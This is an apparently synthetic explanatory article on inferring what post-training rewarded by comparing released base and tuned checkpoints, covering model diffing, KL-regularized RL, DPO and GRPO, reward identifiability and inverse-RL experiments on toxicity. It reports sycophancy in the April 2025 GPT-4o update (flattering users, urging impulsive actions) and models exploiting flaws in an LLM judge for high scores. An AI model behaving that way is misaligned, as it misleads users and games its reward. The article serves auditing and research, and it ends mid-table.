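# Inferring what a post-training stage optimized for by comparing released model checkpoints

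## What does post-training change, and what can an outsider compare?

A large language model usually goes through two phases of training before release. In pretraining, the developer trains a network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over trillions of tokens of text. This produces a *base model*, which continues the text a user gives it and answers a question only if an answer is a likely continuation. In *post-training*, the developer turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, declines some requests and responds in a certain manner. Developers often describe post-training only in general terms, but some publish the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, from both before and after it. A copy of the weights saved at one point in training is a *checkpoint*, and anyone who has two checkpoints can compare them to look for what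 changed in between.

### From base model to assistant

The usual training stages differ less than you might expect from their names. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) writes them all in one notation. Pretraining maximizes the average log-probability of each next token, weighting every token equally, whatever the quality of the text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) maximizes the same quantity on a small, curated set of prompts paired with exemplary responses. Preference optimization makes the model favor responses people preferred over those they rejected. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model write responses, scores them, and makes high-scoring ones more likely.

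The last two overlap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a reward model on pairs of responses that people have ranked, then uses RL to maximize that model's score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the language model to the ranked pairs. In mathematics and programming, the developer can reward responses without human judgment by checking whether the final answer matches the known one or the code passes the tests.

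The objective that RL maximizes typically has this form:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $r$ the reward and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually the checkpoint from which the RL stage started. The KL term is the average, over the model's own responses, of the *log-ratio* $\log \pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$, which measures how much more likely the trained model is to give a response than the reference model was. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift from the reference. Wang and colleagues differentiate the objective and find that the gradient pushes on each response in proportion to $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$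 times its log-ratio, so the penalty grows as training makes a response more likely.

An outsider with both released checkpoints can compute log-ratios for any response, but only the developer knows the reward and $\beta$. The outsider often lacks the true reference model too, because RL commonly starts from the SFT checkpoint and the developer may have published only the base model.

SFT has no $r$ in its objective; it trains the model to imitate its data. But a reward can be used to select that data. In what Wang and colleagues call RFT, for example, the developer samples several responses per prompt from the model, keeps the ones with correct answers, and fine-tunes on those.

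A commercial post-training stage can optimize for several things at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes fine-tuning a base model on ideal responses written by humans or existing models, then running RL with several reward signals. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The objective is a weighted combination of these signals, and the result depends on the weights. A single update may also combine many small adjustments that staff tested separately.

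### What "trained for" can mean

Someone who asks what a model was trained for may mean what the developer intended, what reward or data the developer used, what behavior the model learned, or what side effects training had. These can differ even when nothing goes wrong. For example, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by applying RL directly to a base model, with rewards mainly for correct final answers. R1-Zero learned to write long chains of reasoning, although DeepSeek had given it no supervised examples of reasoning.

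When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025, the training reward diverged badly from what the company intended. OpenAI wanted to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, described a default personality meant to be useful, supportive and respectful. Its Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. But OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and it later judged that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began a full rollback three days later.

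OpenAI had the reward signals, the data and every checkpoint, and it still released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Its offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, and the expert testers who felt that something was slightly off were mostly worried about tone and style. Afterwards, OpenAI offered an "early assessment" that each change "may have played a part", and said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company had given a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. So OpenAI was also inferring how its reward had produced the behavior, though with much better evidence than anyone outside had.

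The weights would be identical whether OpenAI intended the flattery or it was a side effect, so evidence of intent has to come from documents and testimony. Comparing two checkpoints can at best help answer the other questions, some more easily than others.

The easiest claim to support is about the *topic* of the training, such as medicine, chess, or flattery. This claim can be right without establishing the direction of the change, since training a model to flatter and training it to stop may both leave traces related to flattery. A stronger claim is about *behavior*, for example that the post-trained model endorses a user's bad plan more often than the earlier model did. Anyone can check this by running both models on the same prompts. The strongest claim names the *objective*, meaning what the stage rewarded or taught the model to imitate. For GPT-4o, an example would be that a thumbs-up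 signal was added to the reward and weakened the influence of an older signal. Observing the flattery doesn't establish this, because fine-tuning on obsequious sample answers could also have produced it, as could a reward model trained on the choices of raters who enjoy praise.

### Why compare two models at all

Understanding a large network from scratch is very hard. Comparing two checkpoints is appealing because it lets an outsider set aside what they share, which is most of the network. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) argue that fine-tuning typically takes far less compute than pretraining and makes more targeted changes, so those changes should be easier to understand than the whole model. They open with the GPT-4o update and ask whether such a comparison could have caught it.

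*Model diffing* takes its name from software, where a programmer reviews a new version by reading only the "diff", the list of changed lines. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group that formulated the problem in 2018. Chris Olah, a member of the team, presented it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. Researchers had compared neural networks long before that, but much of the older work produced an overall score for how similar two networks' internal representations were. The Clarity team wanted to audit a new model by looking at how it had changed from one already in use. Such an audit has to spot worrying behavior, which is less demanding than recovering the reward behind it.

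Researchers have since used the term "model diffing" in two ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as finding internal features or circuits that only one of the models has, or that both have but use differently. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to methods that use only the two models' answers. Both uses fit the broad sense of comparing two related models to find what changed.

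The argument for comparing checkpoints depends on the assumption that post-training changes the model only slightly. Lindsey and colleagues cite findings that fine-tuned models largely reuse the mechanisms of their base models, and that tools for reading a base model's internals mostly still work on its fine-tuned descendants. The assumption seems safe for a model fine-tuned on one narrow subject, but it's shakier for the full post-training that turns a base model into an assistant. Dumas and colleagues took a method that OpenAI had used to detect bad behavior after narrow fine-tuning and tried it on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They looked for concepts from the base model that were more active in the chat version, and found nothing they could interpret. One of their several guesses is that the base and chat models were too different.

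Base models can probably already flatter or deceive, and fine-tuning changes how often they do it and what triggers it. A good comparison therefore has to detect changes in degree as well as new behaviors.

### What each kind of access permits

An outsider who downloads both checkpoints can run any text through each model and record everything it computes. A language model is a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a vector for every token. These vectors are its *activations*, and in Gemma 2 2B each holds 2,304 numbers. The outsider can subtract one model's activations or weights from the other's, or combine parts of both into a single model.

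Dumas and colleagues replaced the layers of Gemma's base version step by step with layers from the chat version. By the time half the layers were replaced, the hybrid had begun to follow instructions. When asked who had trained them, early hybrids named ChatGPT by OpenAI. The model identified itself as Google's Gemma only after the replacement had reached somewhere between layers 20 and 25. The researchers presume that the chat layers supplied the idea of being a chatbot and the base layers filled in the most familiar name. If so, it would be a mistake to treat the ChatGPT answer as a clue to Google's post-training data.

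Raw activations are hard to read because a network seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons, spreading each concept over many numbers. A *sparse dictionary* is a small second network that tries to undo this. For a single layer with activation $a$, it computes

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat a=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

and researchers train it to make $\hat a$ close to $a$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. (ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.) Each entry of $f$ then measures how strongly one learned direction, a *latent*, is present. The commonest kind of sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder; a crosscoder is a variant trained on two models at once.

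Ideally, a latent stands for one concept, such as a request for something harmful. Researchers name it by reading the texts on which it is active, so the name is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for "confessing previous faults" that appears only in the fine-tuned model. Finding it there doesn't establish that the model uses it to produce any behavior, and the base model might still contain something else that could do the same job. Researchers who have the weights can test such a hypothesis by adding the latent's direction to the activations and reading what the model then writes.

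An outsider who can see only next-token scores cannot run that test but can still make other comparisons. Before a model picks a token, it gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $\ell^v$, the *logit*, and converts the scores to probabilities by the softmax rule, $p(v)=e^{\ell^v}/\sum_u e^{\ell^u}$. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that runs both models over a body of text, computes how the fine-tuned model's scores differ from the base model's at each position, and combines the results into a ranked list of the tokens most characteristic of the fine-tuned model. An outsider can also compute the log-ratio of a whole response by adding up, token by token, the differences in log-probability between the two models.

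Outsiders often have only the text that models produce. Kempf and colleagues use a language model to read many pairs of answers to the same prompts and describe how the two models that wrote them differ. They point out that standard evaluations find only the tendencies their designers thought to test, which is how OpenAI missed the sycophancy. An open-ended comparison may do better, though it still depends on prompts that bring out the difference.

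A model's answers can also change when its weights don't, which makes them weaker evidence about training. On the Sunday before the rollback, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt, the standing instructions it is given before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. Someone who saw only the answers could have mistaken the effect of that change for the effect of training.

To test these methods, researchers need cases where they already know the answer, so they build *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unusual property. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) used ten, with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts or a secret word for a guessing game. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general, or subliminal learning, in which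 a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. A common way to build a model organism is *synthetic document fine-tuning*, in which researchers generate documents that state or imply a chosen set of facts and train the model on them.

Researchers can score a method on model organisms because they know how those models were trained. Nobody can do this on a commercial assistant whose training is undisclosed. But most model organisms have had one narrow change trained into them, while a released assistant has been through several broad stages of training, so a method's success on model organisms is weak evidence that it works on released assistants.

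### Who publishes the "before"

According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, American laboratories generally keep the weights of their most capable models private, so users can talk to GPT or Claude but can't download them.

Developers who publish weights don't always publish a base checkpoint. Raschka remarked early in 2026, in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, that many companies now share only their fine-tuned models. For its 2026 model V4-Flash, DeepSeek lists both the tuned model and V4-Flash-Base in its public collection on Hugging Face, the site where most developers post open models. Moonshot, another Chinese company, published a base checkpoint in July 2025 in its *Kimi-K2* collection. For its much larger 2026 model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, the model card *Kimi K3* covers only a tuned model and gives no reason for omitting a base.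 For Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists the tuned model, a small helper model that speeds up generation, and compressed copies, but no base. Meta distilled Glimmer from its larger Muse model, so Muse might be the most informative model to compare it with in any case.

Even when both checkpoints are published, they can be hard to compare. Hugging Face lists V4-Flash-Base at 292 billion parameters and V4-Flash at 158 billion, probably because the tuned version's files pack the weights more tightly. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to run on four-bit weights from the SFT stage onward. If Moonshot released a base checkpoint, the difference between the two sets of weights would mix the effects of that compression with what the model learned in post-training.

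A few developers release checkpoints from every stage of training. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) uses two such model families. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMoE has Base, SFT, DPO and Instruct checkpoints, and AMD's Instella has Pretrain, Midtrain, Base, SFT, DPO and Think. An outsider can use these to compare consecutive stages instead of only the base and final models. These families are also among the best documented available, so the models that are easiest to compare tend to be the ones whose training requires the least guesswork.

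## Do two checkpoints determine the reward between them?

Two checkpoints nearly determine the reward in one idealized case. Suppose a developer trains a base model with RL on the objective given earlier, reward minus $\beta$ times a KL penalty, and training reaches the optimum. Anyone with both checkpoints can then compute the difference in reward between any two responses to the same prompt, up to a single unknown scale factor. Real post-training departs from this case in several ways, some more damaging than others.

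### The ideal case

For one prompt $x$, let $\pi$ be the post-trained model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the base model. The *KL divergence* of $\pi$ from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the average log-ratio over $\pi$'s own responses. It is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of this divergence.

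To find the best model, define a target distribution that multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the first equation for $r$ and putting the result into the objective for that prompt gives

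$$J=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

an identity that *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves in an appendix. Training can't change the first term, and the second is never positive, so $J$ is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and nowhere else. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the result as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ in the role of the evidence.

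Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the solution around to express the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The equation was derived to make training models simpler, but an outsider can also use it to interpret a log-ratio. Its last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when you subtract one response's reward from another's.

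Take a prompt with three possible responses and $\beta=1$:

| Response | Base probability | Reward | Base probability × exp(reward) | Post-trained probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column sums to $Z\approx 2.793$, and dividing each of its entries by $Z$ gives the post-trained probabilities. The log-ratios differ by exactly 1 from row to row, as the rewards do.

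Response B earned a reward of 1 and still became slightly less likely, because C gained so much. A negative log-ratio therefore doesn't mean that the developer penalized a response. The log-ratio averaged over the base model's own responses is negative whenever the two models differ. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) use this in *From r to Q* to explain a puzzling result. They fine-tuned a small model on summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it on ranked pairs. The log-ratios of preferred and rejected summaries both fell, while the gap between them grew.

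Two checkpoints don't fully determine the reward between them, since rewards of 10, 11 and 12 for three answers to a prompt would have produced the same post-trained model as rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and they show that equivalent rewards have the same optimum. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) also note in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that reward differences between completions for the same prompt are identifiable, unlike absolute rewards. So an outsider can't tell by comparing the checkpoints whether the developer's reward rated the worst answer to a chess question above the best answer to a medical one.

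The scale of the reward is unknown too. Halving both the rewards and $\beta$ in the example leaves $r/\beta$ the same for every response, so all the probabilities stay the same. An outsider who assumes $\beta=1$ would then infer reward gaps of 1 when the true gaps were 0.5. Knowing $\beta$, or the true gap for a single pair of responses, would determine the scale.

### When training departs from the ideal

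The calculation gives an answer even when its assumptions are false. If two models give every response nonzero probability and the reward is defined as the log-ratio between them, the second model is exactly optimal for that reward with $\beta=1$, whatever its developer did. A sensible-looking table of recovered rewards is therefore no evidence that the assumptions hold.

Developers often stop training before it has converged. In a favorable case, this changes only the scale of the inferred reward. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) shows that when the penalty is strong, the optimum is nearly the same as the result of a single step of natural policy gradient, a training method that measures its steps by how much the model's probabilities change. If a run of that kind is stopped early, it looks like a finished run with a larger $\beta$.

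Log-ratios are a less reliable guide to the rewards after ordinary gradient ascent. In a model with one adjustable logit per response, the first training step changes each logit in proportion to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the base model's average reward. In the example $\bar r$ is 0.7, so the logits of A, B and C change by −0.35, 0.09 and 0.26 times the step size. Treating the log-ratios as rewards would make the gap between A and B look about 2.6 times as large as the gap between B and C, though the true gaps are equal. With base probabilities of 0.5, 0.48 and 0.02, even the order would be wrong, because B would gain more than C. Real networks share weights among responses and so distort the rewards differently, but a good response that the base model seldom gives is still likely to look worse than it was.

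Some developers leave out the KL penalty. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) sets it to zero by default, and *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found that dropping it made little difference to the accuracy of a small Qwen model. Without a penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty counteracts but doesn't remove. In the example, C would have probability 1, so the outsider could tell that C scored highest but not whether A scored higher than B.

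Many reasoning models are trained with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so every model that always answers correctly is optimal. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that RL on a model's own samples tends toward the solutions closest to the base model in KL divergence. The closest optimal model is the base model restricted to its correct answers. If training reached this model, each correct answer would have a log-ratio of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the base model's chance of solving the problem. The log-ratios would separate right answers from wrong ones quite well, but their size would measure the difficulty of the problem. For the same reward of 1, the log-ratio would be about 1.39 if the base model solved the problem a quarter of the time and 0.11 if it solved it nine times in ten.

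The reasoning before the answer causes another difficulty. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) points out that a reward for correct final answers doesn't constrain the wording of the reasoning, which can drift far from ordinary language. In the ideal case this couldn't happen, because two responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. If the outsider still treats the log-ratios as rewards, the developer will seem to have rewarded strange wording.

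The choice of algorithm matters as well. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out where this training settles, and it isn't at the exponential formula. If $a(y)$ is the average normalized reward of a response and $\bar a$ its mean over the model's responses, the settled model satisfies

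$$\pi(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{1-(a(y)-\bar a)/\beta}.$$

The outsider could invert this formula too, using $-\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ in place of the log-ratio, but would recover only the normalized reward. Doubling every reward changes nothing in GRPO, even with $\beta$ fixed. In groups of two, the better response always gets a normalized reward of 1 and the worse −1, so rewards of 0, 1 and 100 would train the same model as 0, 1 and 2. Vojnovic and Yun show that the exponential form returns if GRPO is changed both to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation and to use the usual KL penalty instead of its own version.

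A published $\beta$ may not reflect the penalty that training actually applied. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examined four common ways of coding the penalty and found that only one gives the correct gradient on average. GRPO's version trains stably but doesn't optimize the intended objective. In another version, the penalty's average gradient is zero, so a developer can set $\beta$ to 0.1 and in effect train with no penalty.

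PPO and GRPO also clip their updates, which removes the incentive to change a response's probability by more than a small factor in one update. Vojnovic and Yun leave this clipping out of their analysis because it has no effect once the model has stopped changing. It does affect how the model changes during training, and therefore the result of a run that ends early. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyzes a different kind of clipping, which limits the log-ratio inside the penalty. Past the clipping point the penalty stops growing, so the log-ratio no longer measures the reward there.

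Finally, training can only score responses that the model produces. If the example also included a response D, with a base probability of one in a billion and a reward of 5, its log-ratio under the formula should be about 4. But the developer would need to sample around a billion responses to that prompt to see D once, so in practice training would never score it. D would still have a log-ratio between the two checkpoints, but it would reflect only how the network generalized from other responses.

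### Preference data and imitation

Preference training also leads to this formula. It usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference and a gap of 2 to 88%. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues substituted their inverted formula into Bradley–Terry, which canceled the unknown $Z(x)$. The resulting method, DPO, trains the language model so that its log-ratios predict the labels. With unlimited labels that follow Bradley–Terry and a flexible enough model, DPO reaches the same optimum as RL on the underlying reward. An outsider who knew $\beta$ could then estimate from the log-ratios how often annotators preferred one answer to another.

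In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the two methods agree only under a further condition. The condition is $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}>-\Delta r/\beta$ for every pair in the data, where $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the base model's log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and $\Delta r$ is the reward gap. This means that the RL optimum must favor the response people preferred. In the three-response example, C beats A by 2 units of reward and $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is −0.92. The condition holds for $\beta=1$ but fails for $\beta=3$, when the optimal model still gives A more often than C. They show that when the condition fails, DPO can get stuck with a model that has moved toward the preferred response but still favors the rejected one.

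Their claim that the methods agree "if and only if" this condition holds seems too strong. With unlimited Bradley–Terry labels, DPO's loss is lowest when $\beta$ times the gap in log-ratios equals the reward gap. This is also the RL optimum, whichever response the base model was more likely to give. Limited data are more likely to cause trouble. If annotators label each pair only once, the loss keeps falling as the gap in log-ratios grows, even past the right value. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that found this kind of overfitting. The $\beta=3$ case is encouraging for an outsider because comparing the checkpoints shows which way training pushed, which the post-trained model alone would not show. The log-ratio is still 0.67 higher for C than for A, even though the finished model is more likely to answer A.

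The outsider also needs to know which preference loss the developer used. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with IPO, a variant that fits the same log-ratios to a different target. Under IPO, the underlying reward is the chance that people prefer a response to one drawn from the reference model, so it always lies between 0 and 1. The same pair of checkpoints therefore implies different rewards under DPO and IPO. Hu and colleagues also prove that if losses in this family improve the model on prompts where it was poor, they make it worse on prompts where it was already ideal. So a change in the model's responses to a prompt doesn't imply that the developer saw anything to fix there.

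Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward, but it produces log-ratios like any other training. If the model fits its data perfectly, a response's log-ratio is the log of the ratio between its frequency in the data and its frequency in the base model's output. Some researchers call this log-ratio a reward. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of a method for inferring rewards from demonstrations, and *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Li and colleagues also used the inferred reward for further RL, which produced models that followed instructions better than the fine-tuned ones. The inferred reward is useful, but it summarizes the training examples, and the developer never had such a reward to disclose.

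### Rewards for single tokens

A log-ratio for a whole response is a sum over its tokens, so it is tempting to look for the tokens that the developer rewarded. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues show what the individual terms mean. If $s$ is the text so far, $a$ the next token and $s'$ the text with that token added, then at the optimum

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)}=r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s),$$

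where $V$, the *value*, measures how much reward the best model can still expect from that point, less the KL penalty. The whole expression is the *advantage* of the token: how much better the prospects are after choosing it.

Suppose a model can answer only "very good", "very bad", "quite good" or "quite bad", and the base model gives each answer a quarter of the time. With $\beta=1$, the developer gives a reward of 1.61 for "very good" and 0 for the others. The optimal model says "very good" 62.5% of the time and each other answer 12.5% of the time. The log-ratio of "very" is 0.41, and that of "good" after it is 0.51. The developer didn't reward "very" itself, but the word became more likely because it can lead to the rewarded answer. A different developer who gave each word a reward equal to its log-ratio, including 0.41 for "very" and 0.51 for the "good" after it, would have ended up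 with the same model.

In general, you can add to each token's reward any function of the text up to and including that token, and subtract the same function of the text before it, without changing the optimal model. Summed over a whole response, these terms cancel except at the two ends. So the outsider can recover the total reward of a response, up to the usual constant and scale, but not how the developer distributed it over the tokens.

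Token scores can still help locate the parts of a response that matter. Rafailov and colleagues introduced two errors into a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. A DPO-trained model's token scores changed noticeably at both errors and hardly at all elsewhere, although the model was trained only on labels for whole summaries. This single example does not show how often the method works.

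### What other observations could settle

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers an agent's reward from its behavior, have studied this ambiguity since the 1990s. Without further assumptions, behavior doesn't determine the reward, because a constant reward makes every behavior optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies an agent that maximizes reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy, or randomness, of its choices. This is the KL-penalized problem with a uniform base model. Such an agent takes better actions more often instead of always taking the best one, so its action probabilities carry information about the size of rewards.

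Even so, Cao and colleagues prove that perfect knowledge of the agent's probabilities leaves the reward undetermined. For any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward explains the behavior and has $v$ as its value function:

$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s')+v(s).$$

Here $T$ gives the probability of each next state, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Counting unknowns explains the result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behavior supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves one unknown per state. For a language model, every possible beginning of a text is a state, so each one has its own unknown.

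Cao and colleagues also show that the combined behavior of two agents with the same reward determines that reward up to a constant if the agents have different discount rates, or if their environments respond differently enough to their actions. This result is hard to apply to chat models, which are usually trained without discounting and all have the same environment, where choosing a token appends it to the text. Agents that use tools are more promising, since a developer could train two of them with the same reward and different tools. But Cao and colleagues warn that if the two environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated probabilities cause large errors in the reward.

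They also prove that a single agent can be enough if it acts over a fixed number of steps, its reward doesn't change with time, and its possible paths through the states are varied enough. The proof requires states that the agent can reach at different times, but a text gets longer with every token, so it never returns to an earlier state.

More modest evidence would help someone with two released checkpoints. Knowing $\beta$, or the reward gap between two responses to the same prompt, would set the scale, and knowing the reward of one response per prompt would fix that prompt's constant. Checkpoints from late in training would show whether the log-ratios had stopped changing. If the developer had trained two different base models with the same reward, the log-ratio gaps between the same responses should match across the two checkpoint pairs, up to one common factor. A clear mismatch would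 rule out the ideal case, though a match wouldn't reveal the scale.

### From a table of rewards to a purpose

Even if the outsider obtains the correct reward gaps for thousands of responses, the gaps alone don't show which qualities were rewarded. If C is the most accurate of the three responses and also the most flattering, gaps of 1 and 2 fit a reward for accuracy, a reward for flattery or an equal mixture of the two. Mixtures are the normal case, judging by OpenAI's description of its own post-training, and a log-ratio can at best reveal the weighted total.

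A correctly recovered reward would also include the developer's mistakes. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* trained Llama 3.1 8B to maximize scores from a language-model judge. At every penalty weight tested, the trained models exploited flaws in the judge, earning high scores that a stronger judge did not confirm. A correct reward table for those models would reproduce the weaker judge's scores, including the effects of its flaws, and an outsider might mistake those effects for something the developers wanted.

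Cao and colleagues argue that it matters in practice which explanation is right, because a reward that merely reproduces an agent's present behavior may predict its behavior badly once circumstances change. To tell whether the reward favored accuracy or flattery, the outsider needs prompts on which the accurate and flattering answers differ. If the developer's training prompts included few of those, training may rarely have rewarded one over the other.

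## How well have reward functions been reconstructed in practice?

Researchers test reward reconstruction by tuning a model on a reward they know, estimating the reward from the tuned model, and comparing the two. The best estimates rank responses much as the true reward does, and a new model trained on them behaves much like the original tuned model. But none of the experiments described below used a released model with an undisclosed reward, and in several the investigators were looking specifically for toxicity.

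### Toxicity as the test case

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Insights from the Inverse*. They used RL to tune two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. To estimate that reward, they added one linear layer to the untuned model and trained it to score the tuned model's non-toxic text above the untuned model's toxic text. The loss penalized wrong orderings more than it rewarded right ones.

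They then used the estimated rewards to classify online comments that people had labeled as toxic or not. The reward from the 70M model was right 84% of the time and the one from the 410M model 89%, slightly better than the true reward. A perfect copy would have made the same mistakes as the true reward, but an appendix reports that the 410M estimate agreed with it on only 72% of held-out comments. On 14.6% the estimate was right and the true reward wrong, so on the other 13.4% the true reward was right and the estimate wrong. The estimate recognized toxicity about as well as the true reward, but it often made different mistakes.

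It is also unclear how much the estimates depended on the tuned models. The description of the training data suggests that Joselowitz and colleagues used labeled comments, which they call "perfect demonstrations", in place of the two models' outputs. If so, the accuracy mostly measures how well a linear layer learns to recognize toxicity from labeled examples.

In another run, RL barely changed how toxic the text was, and the reward function estimated from the 70M model classified every comment as non-toxic. Methods of this kind cannot recover a reward that did not change the model's behavior.

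Joselowitz and colleagues also found the ambiguity that theory predicts. They saved an estimate of the reward function after each of 60 training passes. Eight of these estimates classified comments about equally well, but some gave large bonuses for clean text and others gave large penalties for toxic text. The researchers see this as a strength because a practitioner can choose the reward that suits the task, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which reward the developer used.

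Training new models on the estimated rewards provided a further check. For the 70M model, the measured rate of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2% with the estimated reward and to 6.7% with the true reward. For the 410M model, the true reward lowered the rate only from 23.7% to 22.2%, so the 22.3% reached with the estimated reward is weak evidence that the estimate was accurate.

### Difficult pairs and uncertain rewards

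The same group at Imperial College London then looked for more informative training examples. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) introduced failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning, which concentrates on pairs of responses that the estimated reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. One part of the reward model learns from all the pairs, while a second part learns only from these failures and has to separate the two responses in each pair more decisively. The method starts with obvious errors and moves on to subtler ones. It can identify failures from toxicity labels or, without labels, from small gaps between its own scores.

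Patel and colleagues again used a known toxicity classifier as the reward, with models of 135 to 410 million parameters. They measured how well each estimate separated toxic from non-toxic text (AUC, where 0.5 is chance) and how far it was from the true reward after adjusting for scale and offset (STARC, where lower is better). One family of methods gave these results on Pythia-410M:

| Method | AUC | STARC distance |
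|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures found with labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failures found without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

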